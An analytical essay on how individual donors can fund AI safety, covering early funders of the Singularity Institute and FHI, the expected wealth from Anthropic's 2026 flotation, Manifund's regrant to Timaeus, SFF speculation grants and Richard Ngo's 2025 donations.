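In 2018, a writer looking for opportunities for individual donors reviewed what the Singularity Institute, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and GiveWell had done up to 2010, and tried to trace how that work had affected the AI safety field by 2018. Small donors had supplied a substantial part of the Singularity Institute's budget.

The review found that the organisations' planned work was mostly not what mattered. The Singularity Institute's early research had little influence on later technical work, apart from some decision theory. Its larger effects came from the website LessWrong, which spread a distinctive culture through meetups around the world, and from the people the institute drew in. The reviewer knew two people who traced their full-time work on AI safety to the institute's summer fellowship, and guessed there were at least two more.

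The Future of Humanity Institute had a similar history. Its founder, Nick Bostrom, spent 14 years building an academic reputation, with more than a hundred papers, before *Superintelligence* brought the risks of AI to a wide audience. Toby Ord, one of its researchers, co-founded Giving What We Can in 2009, which helped start effective altruism. GiveWell's only work on AI safety in those years was its unfavourable assessment of the Singularity Institute, and it contributed mainly by producing Open Philanthropy.

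The reviewer therefore advised donors to treat a grant partly as a hiring decision, consider the culture a group creates, help people build public platforms, and remember that a small grant today may attract much larger ones. Individual donors can follow the first piece of advice most easily, at least when funding people they know well.

The review is weak evidence that individuals can pick winners. The reviewer called it rough notes and warned that counterfactual credit was very hard to assign. All three organisations were still running in 2018 and had become influential, whereas a fair test would include the groups that took small donors' money in 2005 and disappeared. The reviewer also accepted that early funders could hardly have foreseen the cultural effects that mattered most, so a donor who read the Future of Humanity Institute's plans carefully in 2006 would have been judging the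 wrong thing. The institute's first money came from James Martin, a wealthy writer on computing, and a foundation, rather than from small donors.

The reviewer also predicted that well-established organisations would probably not have large funding gaps again, because the new funders wanted to spend more than the field could use. Eight years later, Scott Alexander named five established groups that could each use another $10 million. Gaps that large funders close can evidently reopen when organisations grow or funders change their minds.

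### The second wave

Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, began trading on the stock market on 18 November 2026. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company was valued at $1.5 trillion and that its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. About half of the staff are in a scheme that matches the shares they pledge to charity (Associated Press, *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*, 2026). For some early staff, the match was three to one (Olson, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, 2026). Anthropic says the founders' and staff pledges, its matching shares and its new fund together come to roughly 20% of its shares.

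The new fund may matter less to AI safety than its size suggests. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to the fund, worth about $56 billion at the offer price, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half. But Anthropic keeps its own safety research inside the company, and its main example of what the fund might do is help workers whose jobs AI disrupts. The fund will not use any of its Anthropic shares to pay for lobbying or political giving.

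Pollard also cites Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimates that the value of the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to philanthropy. Most of this money will go to causes other than AI safety. With logarithmic returns, its effect on the value of a marginal dollar for AI safety depends on how much of it reaches the field. The starting budget here is about $1.85 billion, the sum of Manifund's forecasts for 2026.

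| Share of the $37bn that goes to AI safety | Field's yearly budget | Growth | Fall in a marginal dollar's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $3.7bn | 2 times | 50% |
| 10% | $5.6bn | 3 times | 67% |
| 25% | $11.1bn | 6 times | 83% |
| 45% | $18.5bn | 10 times | 90% |

A hundredfold increase would take about five times the whole $37 billion, so the conditions of 2012, when the field was tiny, won't recur. If AI safety gets 5% or 10% of the new money, a dollar given before that money arrives does two or three times as much good as one given afterward, which is still a large difference by most standards.

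The calculation assumes that the field's opportunities stay the same while the money grows, but they may change. If more capable AI systems create new problems, or safety groups find new uses for computing power, a dollar would lose less of its value than the table shows. A later dollar would lose more if the time left to influence the technology runs out.

### Early compared with whom?

In May 2026, someone who works on AI safety communications and policy argued in a post that donors should give before this money arrives. The author calls for "unhobbled" donors, who will give quickly and directly to risky young projects, put their names to public campaigns, and forgo a tax deduction where necessary. On this view, a dollar can buy things in 2026 that it can't in 2028, because new researchers need time to become useful, organisations need years to earn policymakers' trust, and the first groups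 to frame a debate influence everyone who joins it later. The author thinks such donors can have "orders of magnitude" more impact than large grantmakers, but is less confident about the magnitude than about the main claim.

The argument about time is plausible, but it mostly shows that giving now beats giving later. A small donor in December 2026 is early compared with an Anthropic engineer who will start giving the following summer, but not compared with Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving is also donating before the large money arrives, so it gets the benefit of being early too.

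Coefficient also expects an influx of money. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that the organization might grow a lot, partly "because we want to spend faster in response to these trends". *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026) describes the same thing in global health, where expected AI wealth is already affecting budgets for bednets. It advises people who give thousands of dollars a year to continue as before.

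A large funder that expects its money to be worth half as much in two years should lower its bar and spend more today, until the last dollar it spends now does no more good than the last dollar it spends later. Coefficient can't do this perfectly because it has too few grantmakers to spend as fast as it would like. If it could, individuals would get no advantage over it from timing. The timing argument for small donors in 2026 therefore depends on the staff shortage. Coefficient would like to seed more projects this year, and people with $50,000 and some spare time can seed a few that it doesn't get to.

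In 2012 the barrier was much higher. Open Philanthropy hadn't decided that it wanted to fund AI safety, and nobody with a lot of money was trying to do what the EA Giving Group did.

### How long the gap will last

The May post predicted that the new wealth would arrive slowly, with an Anthropic flotation some way off and a further wait before staff could sell. The flotation came six months later. Staff do face a wait, but not a very long one. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports from the prospectus that directors and officers other than the founders, along with current and former staff and consultants, could sell up to 315 million shares from the first day, worth about $26 billion at the offer price. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that these sales were capped at 10% of the group's restricted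 holdings. More shares, including those of other holders, can be sold from 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February, and another 1.7 billion after the company's annual results. Pollard reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring.

Even the first-day allowance is large relative to the AI safety field. If its holders sold all of it and gave 1% of the proceeds to AI safety, they would give $260 million, more than Longview expects to direct in 2026.

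The money could still take much longer to reach any project. "Deploying philanthropic capital is hard," says Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy matches funders with scientific work. New donors have to find projects or choose someone to find them. They may leave the money in donor-advised funds for years after taking the tax deduction. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion without saying over what period. Share prices are also uncertain. Anthropic opened at $111.50 on its first day and fell about a fifth in three days of trading, closing that Friday at $88.30.

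The length of the delay matters because an early gift may only bring forward something that would have happened anyway. Suppose a new research group gets its first $50,000 in December 2026, and would otherwise have got it from an Anthropic employee in June 2027. The gift brings the funding forward by six months. That is a sixth of the time available if safety work has three years left to make a difference, which is well worth having, but only a twentieth if it has ten. The EA Giving Group had a head start of about three years on Open Philanthropy.

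If AI shares fell, less new money would arrive, and the groups seeded in 2026 would find fewer large funders willing to support them. A small donor whose savings aren't in AI companies would then have done better to keep some money back, because funding would be scarce again. The case for giving everything early is strongest for donors who are confident that the wealth will arrive.

### Planting what others will scale

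The May post's most specific claim is that individuals should start projects and leave the large funders to expand them. New large funders won't be able to build organisations from scratch at first, so they will choose from whatever exists. Whoever pays for the first year of a project may therefore influence how a much larger sum gets spent. The early grants to 80,000 Hours are one example of the pattern, since Coefficient is now its main funder. (Timaeus is a more recent one, from technical research.)

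It is easy to overestimate how much credit the first donors deserve. Suppose some donors give $50,000 each to 20 new projects, $1 million in all. Eighteen come to nothing. The other two do well, and a large funder puts $5 million into each. The large funder would have spent that $10 million anyway, so the first donors have added only the difference in value between these two projects and whatever it would have funded instead.

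If the two projects do 30% more good per dollar than the alternatives, the donors have added the equivalent of $3 million at the large funder's margin, three times what they spent. If one of the two would have found its first $50,000 elsewhere, the return falls to 1.5 times. If the projects are also only 10% better than the alternatives, it falls to half, and the donors would have done better to give their million to the large funder. (The numbers are invented, and leave out any good the projects do while they are small.)

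The same example shows how success stories mislead. Somebody who hears only about the two projects that grew learns that $100,000 of early money produced a gain of $3 million, a return of 30 times, but doesn't hear about the other $900,000. Learning from the Future of Humanity Institute or the EA Giving Group's best-known grants has the same problem, which probably accounts for some of the claims of orders-of-magnitude returns.

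The bigger practical problem is finding 20 projects worth starting. Favaloro's team at Open Philanthropy looked for projects it had missed and found few that were excellent and ready to fund. The May post concedes a similar point. The people best able to found an organisation usually have good jobs already, so a funder has to seek them out and persuade them, and it helps to be able to promise money for the second and third years. A donor with $20,000 can't credibly promise that, but somebody giving $500,000 a year can, at least to one or two small groups.

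Professional funders now give early too. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) announces a pooled fund with a full-time team to make grants that are "early-stage, fast, and tolerant of failure", on the bet that a lot of money is coming and too few organisations exist to use it. Individuals still have the advantage with projects that professionals haven't heard of or would rather avoid for reasons of reputation or tax law.

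A donor's size matters more for this strategy than for topping up grants. Todd thought new organisations below $250,000 were easy to miss, and a medium donor can supply most of that amount alone. A donor giving $50,000 would have to join with four similar donors to start a small team.

The new money will also bring more midsize donors. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and many of them will become millionaires, able to give more than an ordinary professional but less than a foundation. Cameron Meyer Shorb, whose organisation funds research on the welfare of wild animals, told Pollard that he saw an outsize role for midsize donors. In AI safety, the new donors will know many researchers personally and will be able to decide as quickly as anybody. Today's individual donors compare themselves with slow foundations, but from 2027 they will also have to compare themselves with people who share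 most of their advantages and have far more money.

Until the spring, though, they have cash, which most of those people lack. The May post suggests that donors swap donations to take advantage of this. A person who normally gives $50,000 a year to malaria charities could give it to an AI safety project now, and an Anthropic employee with locked-up shares could promise to give to the malaria charities in 2027. If an early dollar for AI safety does twice as much good as a later one, the employee should be willing to give the malaria charities up to $100,000 in return. The malaria donor takes the risk that the shares fall or the employee's plans change, so the trade suits people who know and trust each other.

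## Fast first funding: Timaeus

Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks change as they learn, is a recent example of a project that individuals funded first and a large funder later expanded. In August 2023, four people with modest grant budgets gave it its first research funding. Three years later, it is part of an organisation with a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Manifund, which ran the programme behind the first grant, argues that this success alone was worth all the money the programme has given away.

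### From a six-month project to Resolution

The founders suspected that much of a neural network's internal structure comes from "phase transitions", abrupt changes that sometimes occur during training. They planned to test this by looking for the transitions using singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, and called the approach developmental interpretability. According to their proposal on Manifund, six months of work would produce several papers and a clear idea of whether the approach was worth pursuing. They had no other funding yet, but had applied to SFF and Lightspeed Grants, two programmes whose largest funder was Jaan Tallinn.

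The four individuals gave $143,200, and the founders announced Timaeus in October. Later that autumn it received about $455,000 more. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists $426,000 from its own round and $29,400 from Lightspeed. Manifund (2026) reports further support from both Manifund and SFF in 2024, followed by grants of $2 million and $1.5 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025. (The smaller sum is probably the pair of grants, worth $1,557,000, in Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025).)

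In June 2026, Timaeus joined researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute to form Resolution, a nonprofit that wants to use AI systems to speed up theoretical work on alignment. It hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Coefficient's grant of up to $160 million followed in July. Coefficient's chief executive called it the organisation's biggest technical safety grant yet, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands 160m commitment* (2026). The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

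### How a regrant works

The four individuals were regrantors, people who each get a budget of someone else's money to grant on their own judgement. According to Manifund (2025), donors can pay into its regranting programme as a whole, increase the budget of a regrantor they trust, or nominate a new one. Manifund asks large donors for an extra 5% towards its own costs. It looks for regrantors who are good judges of people, don't already have easy access to funders, and can ideally spend at least five hours a month on the work. Most regrantors now start with about $100,000.

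A regrantor can pick from the proposals on Manifund's website or approach somebody who hasn't asked for money. The regrantor recommends an amount, usually with a public explanation, and doesn't need a committee's agreement. Manifund then sends the money, which can reach the grantee's bank account in less than a week. Other regrantors and ordinary donors can read the explanation and add to the grant.

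Timaeus's main regrantor was Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher. Rachel Weinberg, Marcus Abramovitch and Ryan Kidd gave the rest of the regranted money. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a review for Manifund, Richardson (2025) points out that Hubinger had mentored the founder Jesse Hoogland at MATS, so he had information that an application couldn't easily convey.

According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors in the programme have given $5.1 million in 331 grants to 201 projects. The average grant is therefore about $15,000, but most are smaller. About half of the 146 grants that regrantors made between April 2025 and June 2026 were for $6,000 or less.

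### How long other funders take

Applicants care about how long they wait between asking for money and receiving it. Funders tend to report only part of that time, and they start counting at different points.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) estimates that a full grant round takes six to eight months. This year's main round closed to applications in April, with recommendations due in September. The fund's faster route is a speculation grant, which one of about 40 trusted people can approve alone. According to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, approval could in principle come a week after the request, but there is no deadline for a decision. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for proposals this autumn, promises somewhat less speed but more certainty.

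| Funder | Reported time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund regrants, 2025 | Less than a week, when needed | From recommendation to money in the bank |
| SFF speculation grants, 2025–26 | A week at the earliest, then usually up to a month | From request to decision, then from approval to payment |
| Long-Term Future Fund, January 2022 to April 2023 | 29 days (median) | From application to response |
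| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution, 2026 | Six weeks | From first conversation to confirmation |
| Astralis Foundation, autumn 2026 | Up to eight weeks expected | From application to final decision |
| SFF full round, 2026 | Six to eight months | The whole round, with payment afterwards |

Manifund's figure looks fastest partly because it excludes the time a regrantor spends finding and considering a project. The Long-Term Future Fund's median includes the time spent considering an application, but it doesn't show the longest waits, which lasted months for some applicants in 2023. Lightcone Commons says the average charitable application takes six months or more, but gives no data. In AI safety, a full SFF round takes that long, but most other routes are faster.

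Coefficient approved $160 million in six weeks, so a large funder can move quickly. But like the 12-day grant to the mathematicians' institute, this was a large grant that senior staff badly wanted to make. A $10,000 request may never get their attention. In 2025 Manifund noted that Longview rarely considered grants below $200,000, and that one of Longview's own grantmakers had become a regrantor partly to make smaller grants quickly. An individual donor's speed now matters mostly for projects too small or too new to interest a large funder, since a project that already interests one gets its money only a few weeks sooner from an individual.

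A small donor can decide faster than any funder in the table, since nobody else has to approve the gift. Paying an individual researcher through a charity takes longer. SFF, for instance, funds individuals only if they have a fiscal sponsor, a charity that takes responsibility for the money. Manifund can handle this step for donors who give through it.

### What the first $143,200 bought

Hoogland told Richardson that the money let the team start "months earlier than we otherwise would have". The dates roughly support this. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2023) gives the end of September as the planned deadline for payment, but Manifund's timeline shows SFF's money arriving after the October launch, later in the autumn. The regrant therefore probably arrived two to four months before SFF's money. By the launch, Timaeus had already finished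 a round of hiring research assistants, which would have been difficult without money.

Three months is about a tenth of the time between the regrant and the merger. If starting earlier also moved up every later stage, the group did roughly a tenth more research over those years because of the regrant. That is useful, but a much smaller achievement than creating Timaeus.

A larger claim is that Timaeus might not have existed without the regrant. Hoogland is "pretty sure" that the regrantors' public backing played a significant role in getting money from SFF and others, and Manifund also thinks early comments from Hubinger and Kidd helped. Funding was also scarce that summer. The Long-Term Future Fund, an obvious alternative for a six-month project, had put about 40% of the grants above its funding bar on hold because it was unsure of its future income.

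But other funders knew of Timaeus too. Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) records from the same round include a $20,000 speculation grant to the organisers of a summit on singular learning theory, and $50,900 from Lightspeed for a separate project on developmental interpretability. The Timaeus team had run such a summit that year, with about 180 participants. SFF didn't use a speculation grant to fund Timaeus itself, so the regrantors did fund it sooner, but people advising Tallinn were already interested in the subject. Even Richardson, who was raising money for the regranting programme, thinks Timaeus would probably have got its later funding anyway, and this seems the most reasonable view.

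Manifund makes a short delay seem more important by citing *AI 2040*, a forecast in which the leading AI company is only three months ahead when it fully automates its research. On that view, starting a safety project three months earlier is extremely valuable. But a three-month lead affects what the whole company can do, whereas three months for Timaeus affects one research programme, so the comparison also depends on that programme's results being ready and useful when the company automates its research.

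It is harder for an outsider to judge whether the research itself succeeded. Richardson thinks the six-month project answered its question and the approach is worth pursuing, but describes the review as low-confidence. Timaeus reached the same verdict in *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, but it was asking for more money. Coefficient's grants are better evidence, since its staff had less reason to defend the original decision.

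### The 53-fold return

Manifund imagines that Timaeus was a startup and the regrantors its early investors. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023. In 2026 Resolution raised $160 million, of which Manifund credits 20%, or $32 million, to Timaeus. Dividing the later sum by the earlier one gives the return:

$32,000,000 ÷ $599,700 ≈ 53

The regrantors' $143,200 would then be worth about $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund had budgeted for regranting since it began. For this estimate, Manifund treats each year's gifts as a single funding round and assumes that Timaeus sold the same fraction of its "impact equity" (the credit for its future good) every year.

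The 20% is a guess, but it isn't obviously too high, since four of the seven people on Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. Manifund chose a share lower than four-sevenths because Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution and came from the government institute, may deserve much of the credit. Other reasonable assumptions give very different answers.

| Assumption | Return | Value of the $143,200 |
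|---|---|---|
| Timaeus gets half the credit for $160m | 133 times | $19.1m |
| Manifund's version: 20% of $160m | 53 times | $7.6m |
| 20% of the $108m base grant only | 36 times | $5.2m |
| 10% of $160m | 27 times | $3.8m |
| 20% of $160m, with new shares sold each year | 27 times | $3.9m |

The last row applies the startup comparison more strictly. A startup that raises money usually issues new shares, so its earlier investors end up owning a smaller share of the company. If Timaeus had sold 20% of itself in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the 2023 investors would have kept 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of their original share. That roughly halves the return on the grant, which then no longer covers the cost of the whole programme.

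A more basic problem is that $160 million is what Resolution will cost, so Manifund's calculation would still give 53 if Resolution spent it all and learned nothing. Investors who pay more for a startup's shares are betting on profits that the early investors will also receive. But Coefficient's grant is money it could have spent on something else, and the good comes later, if the research works.

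The method used earlier for the 20 seeded projects gives a fairer figure. If the $32 million does 30% more good at Resolution than in its next best use, the improvement is worth $9.6 million at Coefficient's margin. If there was also a 5% chance that Timaeus would have failed to get going without the regrant, the regrantors' expected contribution is $480,000, or 3.4 times what they gave, plus the value of the earlier start. If the $32 million does only 10% more good, the figure falls to 1.1 times. These inputs are invented, but only very optimistic ones would give a figure anywhere near 53.

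Even a threefold return would be excellent, and more than enough to beat the return on a large funder's last dollar. But Manifund picked this grant as an example after seeing how it turned out, and by its account Timaeus may be the best AI safety grant anybody made in 2023, measured this way. A donor deciding whether to fund regranting needs to know how the other 200 projects turned out.

### The rest of the portfolio

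Manifund reports other successes, several of which needed far less money. In an appeal for its next programme, Manifund (2026) describes a $7,200 regrant that paid for five weeks of Rob Long's research on AI consciousness, when he would otherwise have been applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and carried out welfare evaluations of an Anthropic model. Neuronpedia, which makes tools for examining the inside of neural networks, got its first funding from a $2,500 regrant. DeepMind and Anthropic have since used its software.

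ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, had two part-time staff and a budget of $35,000 a year when regrantors gave it about $37,000. It was covering the Chinese company DeepSeek well before most Western media noticed it. Joel Becker, one of the regrantors, thought that philanthropists avoided China for political reasons and because they lacked expertise. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, received $335,000, but Manifund admits this grant is less impressive because Apollo had already raised $2 million from larger funders.

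Small public grants sometimes attract further funding. Gavin Leech asked for between $8,000 and $17,000 to update a survey of AI safety research, and two regrantors quickly gave $9,000. Open Philanthropy then heard about the project through a post by Manifund and added $5,000, and other donors also gave. The updated survey came out but got less attention than the previous edition, and nobody produced the planned version for policymakers. Neel Nanda, one of the two regrantors, was less sure than Richardson that it had been a good grant.

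Richardson also names three regrants that didn't suit the programme:

- **Epoch AI, $200,000.** Leopold Aschenbrenner funded a confidential pilot for a new AI benchmark. Other donors couldn't learn much from it, Epoch already had large funders, and Richardson worried that benchmarks help companies make AI more capable.
- **The Center for AI Safety, $250,000.** Dan Hendrycks, its director, used a regranting budget to start the centre's own magazine, *AI Frontiers*. A donor who wanted to support Hendrycks's organisation could have given to it directly. Hendrycks disputed the choice of example, because the magazine was only a few weeks old.
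- **SaferAI, $100,000.** Richardson feared that this French policy group was growing faster than its inexperienced leaders could manage. Adam Gleave, who made the grant, answered that it was one of very few groups with any influence on AI policy in the EU, and that it couldn't take Open Philanthropy's money.

Austin Chen of Manifund added that these grants weren't necessarily bad, but they didn't need a regrantor. Together they came to $550,000, nearly four times what the regrantors gave Timaeus and more than a tenth of everything the programme has paid out. Chen noticed that each was a large sum given by one very busy person to an organisation that was already well funded. Busy experts with $200,000 to spend evidently take some of the same shortcuts as a large foundation.

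Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, is the largest recipient of the latest cycle. Five regrantors gave it $365,000, about 18% of the total. One of them said its work was among the biggest influences on their own research, so it was hardly unknown. The grants may well have been a good use of the money, but they aren't evidence that individuals find projects professionals have missed.

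### How large a donor could have done this?

The four regrantors did not fund Timaeus from their own savings. Their grants averaged $35,800, so a donor near the top of the small range could have replaced one of them, but paying for the whole project would have required a medium donor. A small donor could have paid alone for Long's five weeks, Neuronpedia or the first $9,000 for Leech's survey.

The money was easier to supply than the knowledge of whom to fund. Hubinger had worked with Hoogland, and Becker knew that Long was unsure whether to ask AI companies for access to their models. An engineer with $7,200 and no contacts in the field would probably never have heard of either opportunity. These cases are evidence that fast individual judgement can work, but only for small donors who know the field about as well as the regrantors do.

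Manifund recommends its programme to people who give $50,000 or more a year and care about AI safety but haven't followed it closely. It argues mainly that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because most people in the field know of a few good opportunities that nobody else has seen. That is plausible for the first few grants. It also suggests that regrantors should stop when they run out of such opportunities, but Manifund now hopes to give its proven regrantors $200,000 each.

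### Why funders wait for one another

Several funders didn't rush to support Timaeus, but that doesn't mean it was a poor opportunity. Startup investors rush because the earliest ones get the most shares for their money, but a charity has no shares to sell. Lightcone Commons observes that every nonprofit funder would rather be last, since if others pay for a project, that funder has more money left for whatever it especially cares about. Manifund calls this "funder chicken".

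Waiting for another funder to pay is closely related to the dilemma GiveWell described, in which two donors hide their plans from each other, but here the harm is delay. Suppose two funders would each pay $50,000 for a project if they had to. Both wait three months to see whether the other will do it, and then one of them pays. Together they have spent the same $50,000 they would have spent at the start, but the project has lost three months. If the founder takes another job in the meantime, both funders lose the project.

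One commenter on Manifund's post recalled SFF grantmakers writing that they were less likely to fund something if they expected Coefficient to fund it. Each such decision makes sense for SFF, because its money then goes further. But a founder everyone expects Coefficient to fund may wait the longest.

A small donor has the same incentive to wait. The calculations in the last few sections partly support waiting, because a gift that only replaces Coefficient's money achieves little unless the delay would do real damage. Before giving early, a donor should therefore ask the founder what would happen in the next three months without the money, as well as whether somebody else will eventually pay.

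### Repaying the first donor

SFF uses speculation grants to try to reward people for funding projects early. The money all comes from Tallinn, but people called speculators approve the grants. Each speculator has a budget, typically $400,000, that grows or shrinks depending on how their grants are judged in SFF's next full round. By February 2025 their budgets totaled about $20 million, up from $4 million at the start.

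Survival and Flourishing Fund guidance gives an example. Alice has a budget of $200,000 and approves $50,000 for the Beta Institute, which leaves $150,000. In the next full round, SFF's recommenders decide that the institute should get some total, *G*. Tallinn then pays only what is still missing:

max(0, *G* − $50,000)

So the institute doesn't get paid twice, and it keeps Alice's $50,000 even if the round would have given it nothing.

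The recommenders (without Alice, if she is one of them) also judge how good the $50,000 grant was compared with the best dollar in the round. Suppose they judge it as good as $33,000 of those best dollars, and Tallinn has set aside enough to repay speculators at three times that value. Alice's budget then grows by $99,000 to $249,000. If they value her grant at only $10,000, she gets $30,000 back and ends with $180,000. At three times the value, she breaks even when her grant is a third as good per dollar as the best dollar.

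This removes the reason to wait. Alice benefits from funding a project the full round will also want to fund, and if the round agrees with her, Tallinn gets the project started months earlier at no extra cost.

The full round sometimes recommends less than a speculator has already given. In the second half of 2023, a speculator gave the Topos Institute, a mathematical research group, $70,000, and the full round recommended $4,000. Across that round, speculation grants exceeded the later recommendations by about $1.7 million. Some of that gap may reflect the round's limited budget rather than bad grants, but it gives an idea of what speed can cost. Speculators have also become gatekeepers. More than 95% of the applications that SFF evaluated in past rounds had already received a speculation grant, so a founder who can't interest any of the 40 speculators has little chance of reaching the full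 round.

Lightcone Commons addresses the problem by splitting costs in proportion to how much each funder is giving in that round. If one is giving $900,000 and another $100,000, they pay $45,000 and $5,000 towards a $50,000 project, regardless of who noticed it first. Neither gains by holding back within the round, though a funder can still save money by staying out of it. For urgent projects, the platform has "direct grantors", who resemble SFF's speculators. A commenter on Manifund's post thought the platform would normally refill these grantors' budgets after a good grant but not increase them.

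Neither scheme pays anything to an outsider who gives $5,000 of their own money. But SFF has matching pledges, under which a funder promises to add, say, $2 for every $1 that other donors give to a grantee, up to a limit. At that rate, a $5,000 gift brings in another $10,000, as long as other donors wouldn't have used up the pledge anyway.

The commenters on Manifund's post wanted to go further and repay any early donor. If a small funder gives a project $50,000 and Coefficient later gives it $500,000, $50,000 of Coefficient's grant would go back to the small funder, who could grant it again. If a fraction *p* of the donor's grants is repaid each time, the original $50,000 eventually funds $50,000 ÷ (1 − *p*) of early grants, which is $100,000 if half are repaid and $250,000 if four fifths are.

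Such a rule would suit projects like Timaeus, which a large funder is likely to want to fund once it has seen some results. It would also reward donors for guessing what Coefficient will like. A donor who follows that incentive will help good projects start sooner, but will avoid the ones that no large funder will ever support.

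## Funding people the donor knows: Richard Ngo's 2025 donations

A donor can also support people whose work they already know and admire, rather than guess what large funders will want. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, did a good deal of this in 2025, after cashing out some OpenAI equity for the first time. Ngo's *My 2025 donations (so far)* (2025) lists about $460,000 in gifts. Of this, $360,000 was Ngo's own money, more than ten times what Ngo had given in any earlier year, and $100,000 came from a regranting budget at Manifund. That makes Ngo a medium donor, although a small donor could have made the smaller gifts.

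| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Ngo's view by late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone, which runs LessWrong | $100,000 | General support | Still keen |
| Apart Research | $100,000 (Manifund's money) | Hackathons that let people try AI safety research | Would give perhaps $50,000 |
| Sahil, at groundless.ai | $100,000 | A research programme called "live theory" | A bet on Ngo's research taste |
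| Alignment of Complex Systems group | $50,000 | Research | A bet on Ngo's research taste |
| Janus | $50,000 | Experiments on how language models behave | A bet on Ngo's research taste |
| Inference Magazine | about $25,000 | A public debate in London on whether AI could rapidly improve itself | Would give nothing |
| Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel | $20,000 | Conferences on agent foundations, the basic theory of goal-directed systems | Still keen, but warier of conferences |
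| Palladium | $15,000 | Writing on governance and politics | Somebody should fund it, but not Ngo at scale |

Ngo's reasons for giving are mostly about people rather than plans. Ngo gave to Lightcone out of respect for Oliver Habryka, who runs it, and to the Alignment of Complex Systems group out of respect for Jan Kulveit's philosophical and technical thinking. Ngo had found conversations with Sahil valuable, and thought few researchers had such an ambitious and coherent vision of AI's future. But Ngo didn't agree with all of that vision, and was unsure whether Sahil's current plans would achieve it.

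### From the community's priorities to personal taste

At first Ngo tried to give "on behalf of the AI safety community", paying for things the whole field ought to want. By November Ngo preferred to bet on personal research taste. Ngo controlled a tiny share of the field's money and had spent a lot of time developing unusual views, so acting on those views seemed the most likely way to get outsized returns. The CHAI example supports this reasoning, since a donor who copies a large funder's choices can at best match that funder's results.

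Less than half of the money went to the kind of gift Ngo now recommends. The three bets on research taste total $200,000. Another $125,000 went to Apart and the London debate, which Ngo supported because they seemed like things the community should fund. Ngo places Lightcone and the agent foundations conferences somewhere between these two groups.

Ngo explained part of the change in a reply to a reader. Ngo used to suspect that the people who were right about AI early on had been lucky, but has since decided that they were skilled. Ngo therefore no longer wants to recruit large numbers of people and hope something good comes of it, and would rather reach only the very best. That may be correct, but Ngo made the Apart grant in June and by the end of November thought it was twice as large as it should have been, so a donor's judgment can change before a grantee has had time to spend the money.

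The Apart grant may also have been the one that mattered most to its recipient. Apart had warned that its funding would end that month, and according to Manifund, Ngo gave $100,000 of the $135,000 it raised on the platform. The gifts Ngo is proudest of may therefore not be the ones with the largest counterfactual effect.

Ngo next plans to hire research assistants, which could take up most of the following year's "donation" budget. Ngo would like other people who got rich at AI companies to bet on their own research in the same way. Todd had argued similarly in *Despite billions of extra funding, small donors can still have a significant impact* that spending on one's own productivity can have high returns. Todd suggested that people worried about deluding themselves ask whether they would pay for the same thing for a friend, or have somebody else review the decision. Ngo's plan needs a check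 like this because nobody else has to approve the spending when the donor is also the grantee.

### What a colleague can see

The general argument for giving to acquaintances is that a good grant depends heavily on choosing the right person, and a foundation's staff can keep up only so many relationships. Todd suggested paying for a trusted friend to change careers, go to graduate school or try starting a nonprofit. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* (2026) adds that where grantmakers live and what they know about also limit what they notice. Even the critic who attacked Todd's case for topping up grants thought a donor should consider directly funding someone whose promise is hard to show to anyone without private knowledge of it.

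In late 2024, a member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team, writing in a personal capacity, made a more specific argument, which they said several senior colleagues had argued about. People who work on AI risk hear about projects that funders miss, hear of too late or have no time to investigate, and they are better than most donors at comparing projects. Many of them still give to malaria charities or animal welfare to hedge against being wrong about AI, to show that they are sincere, or to keep up their morale. The employee suggested that they work out how much they need to give for those purposes and give the rest to AI safety. Someone who donates $20,000 a year might find that $5,000 for bednets is enough.

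The employee was saving for a gift of at least $10,000 because they had seen enough very good work that Open Philanthropy and other funders couldn't support, or couldn't support in time. But someone at the large funder already knew about that work. An individual could fund it sooner, or get around the funder's restrictions, without knowing anything the funder didn't. The employee's main public recommendation was Epoch AI, which any reader could have found without contacts in the field.

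### Becker's eight grants

Joel Becker's experience gives a better idea of how often private knowledge leads to a grant. Becker became a Manifund regrantor in 2023, with a budget of about $50,000, and planned to rely on an unusually large professional network. Becker had also run a prestigious fellowship and had come to see choosing people as a personal strength.

The network mattered much less than Becker expected. Becker made eight grants totaling about $51,000. Only one, for $10,000, came from asking contacts for recommendations, and the contact who made the recommendation had already funded the same person. Only the $7,200 grant for Rob Long's research on AI consciousness came from private knowledge that Becker would have had anyway. Those two grants made up about a third of the money.

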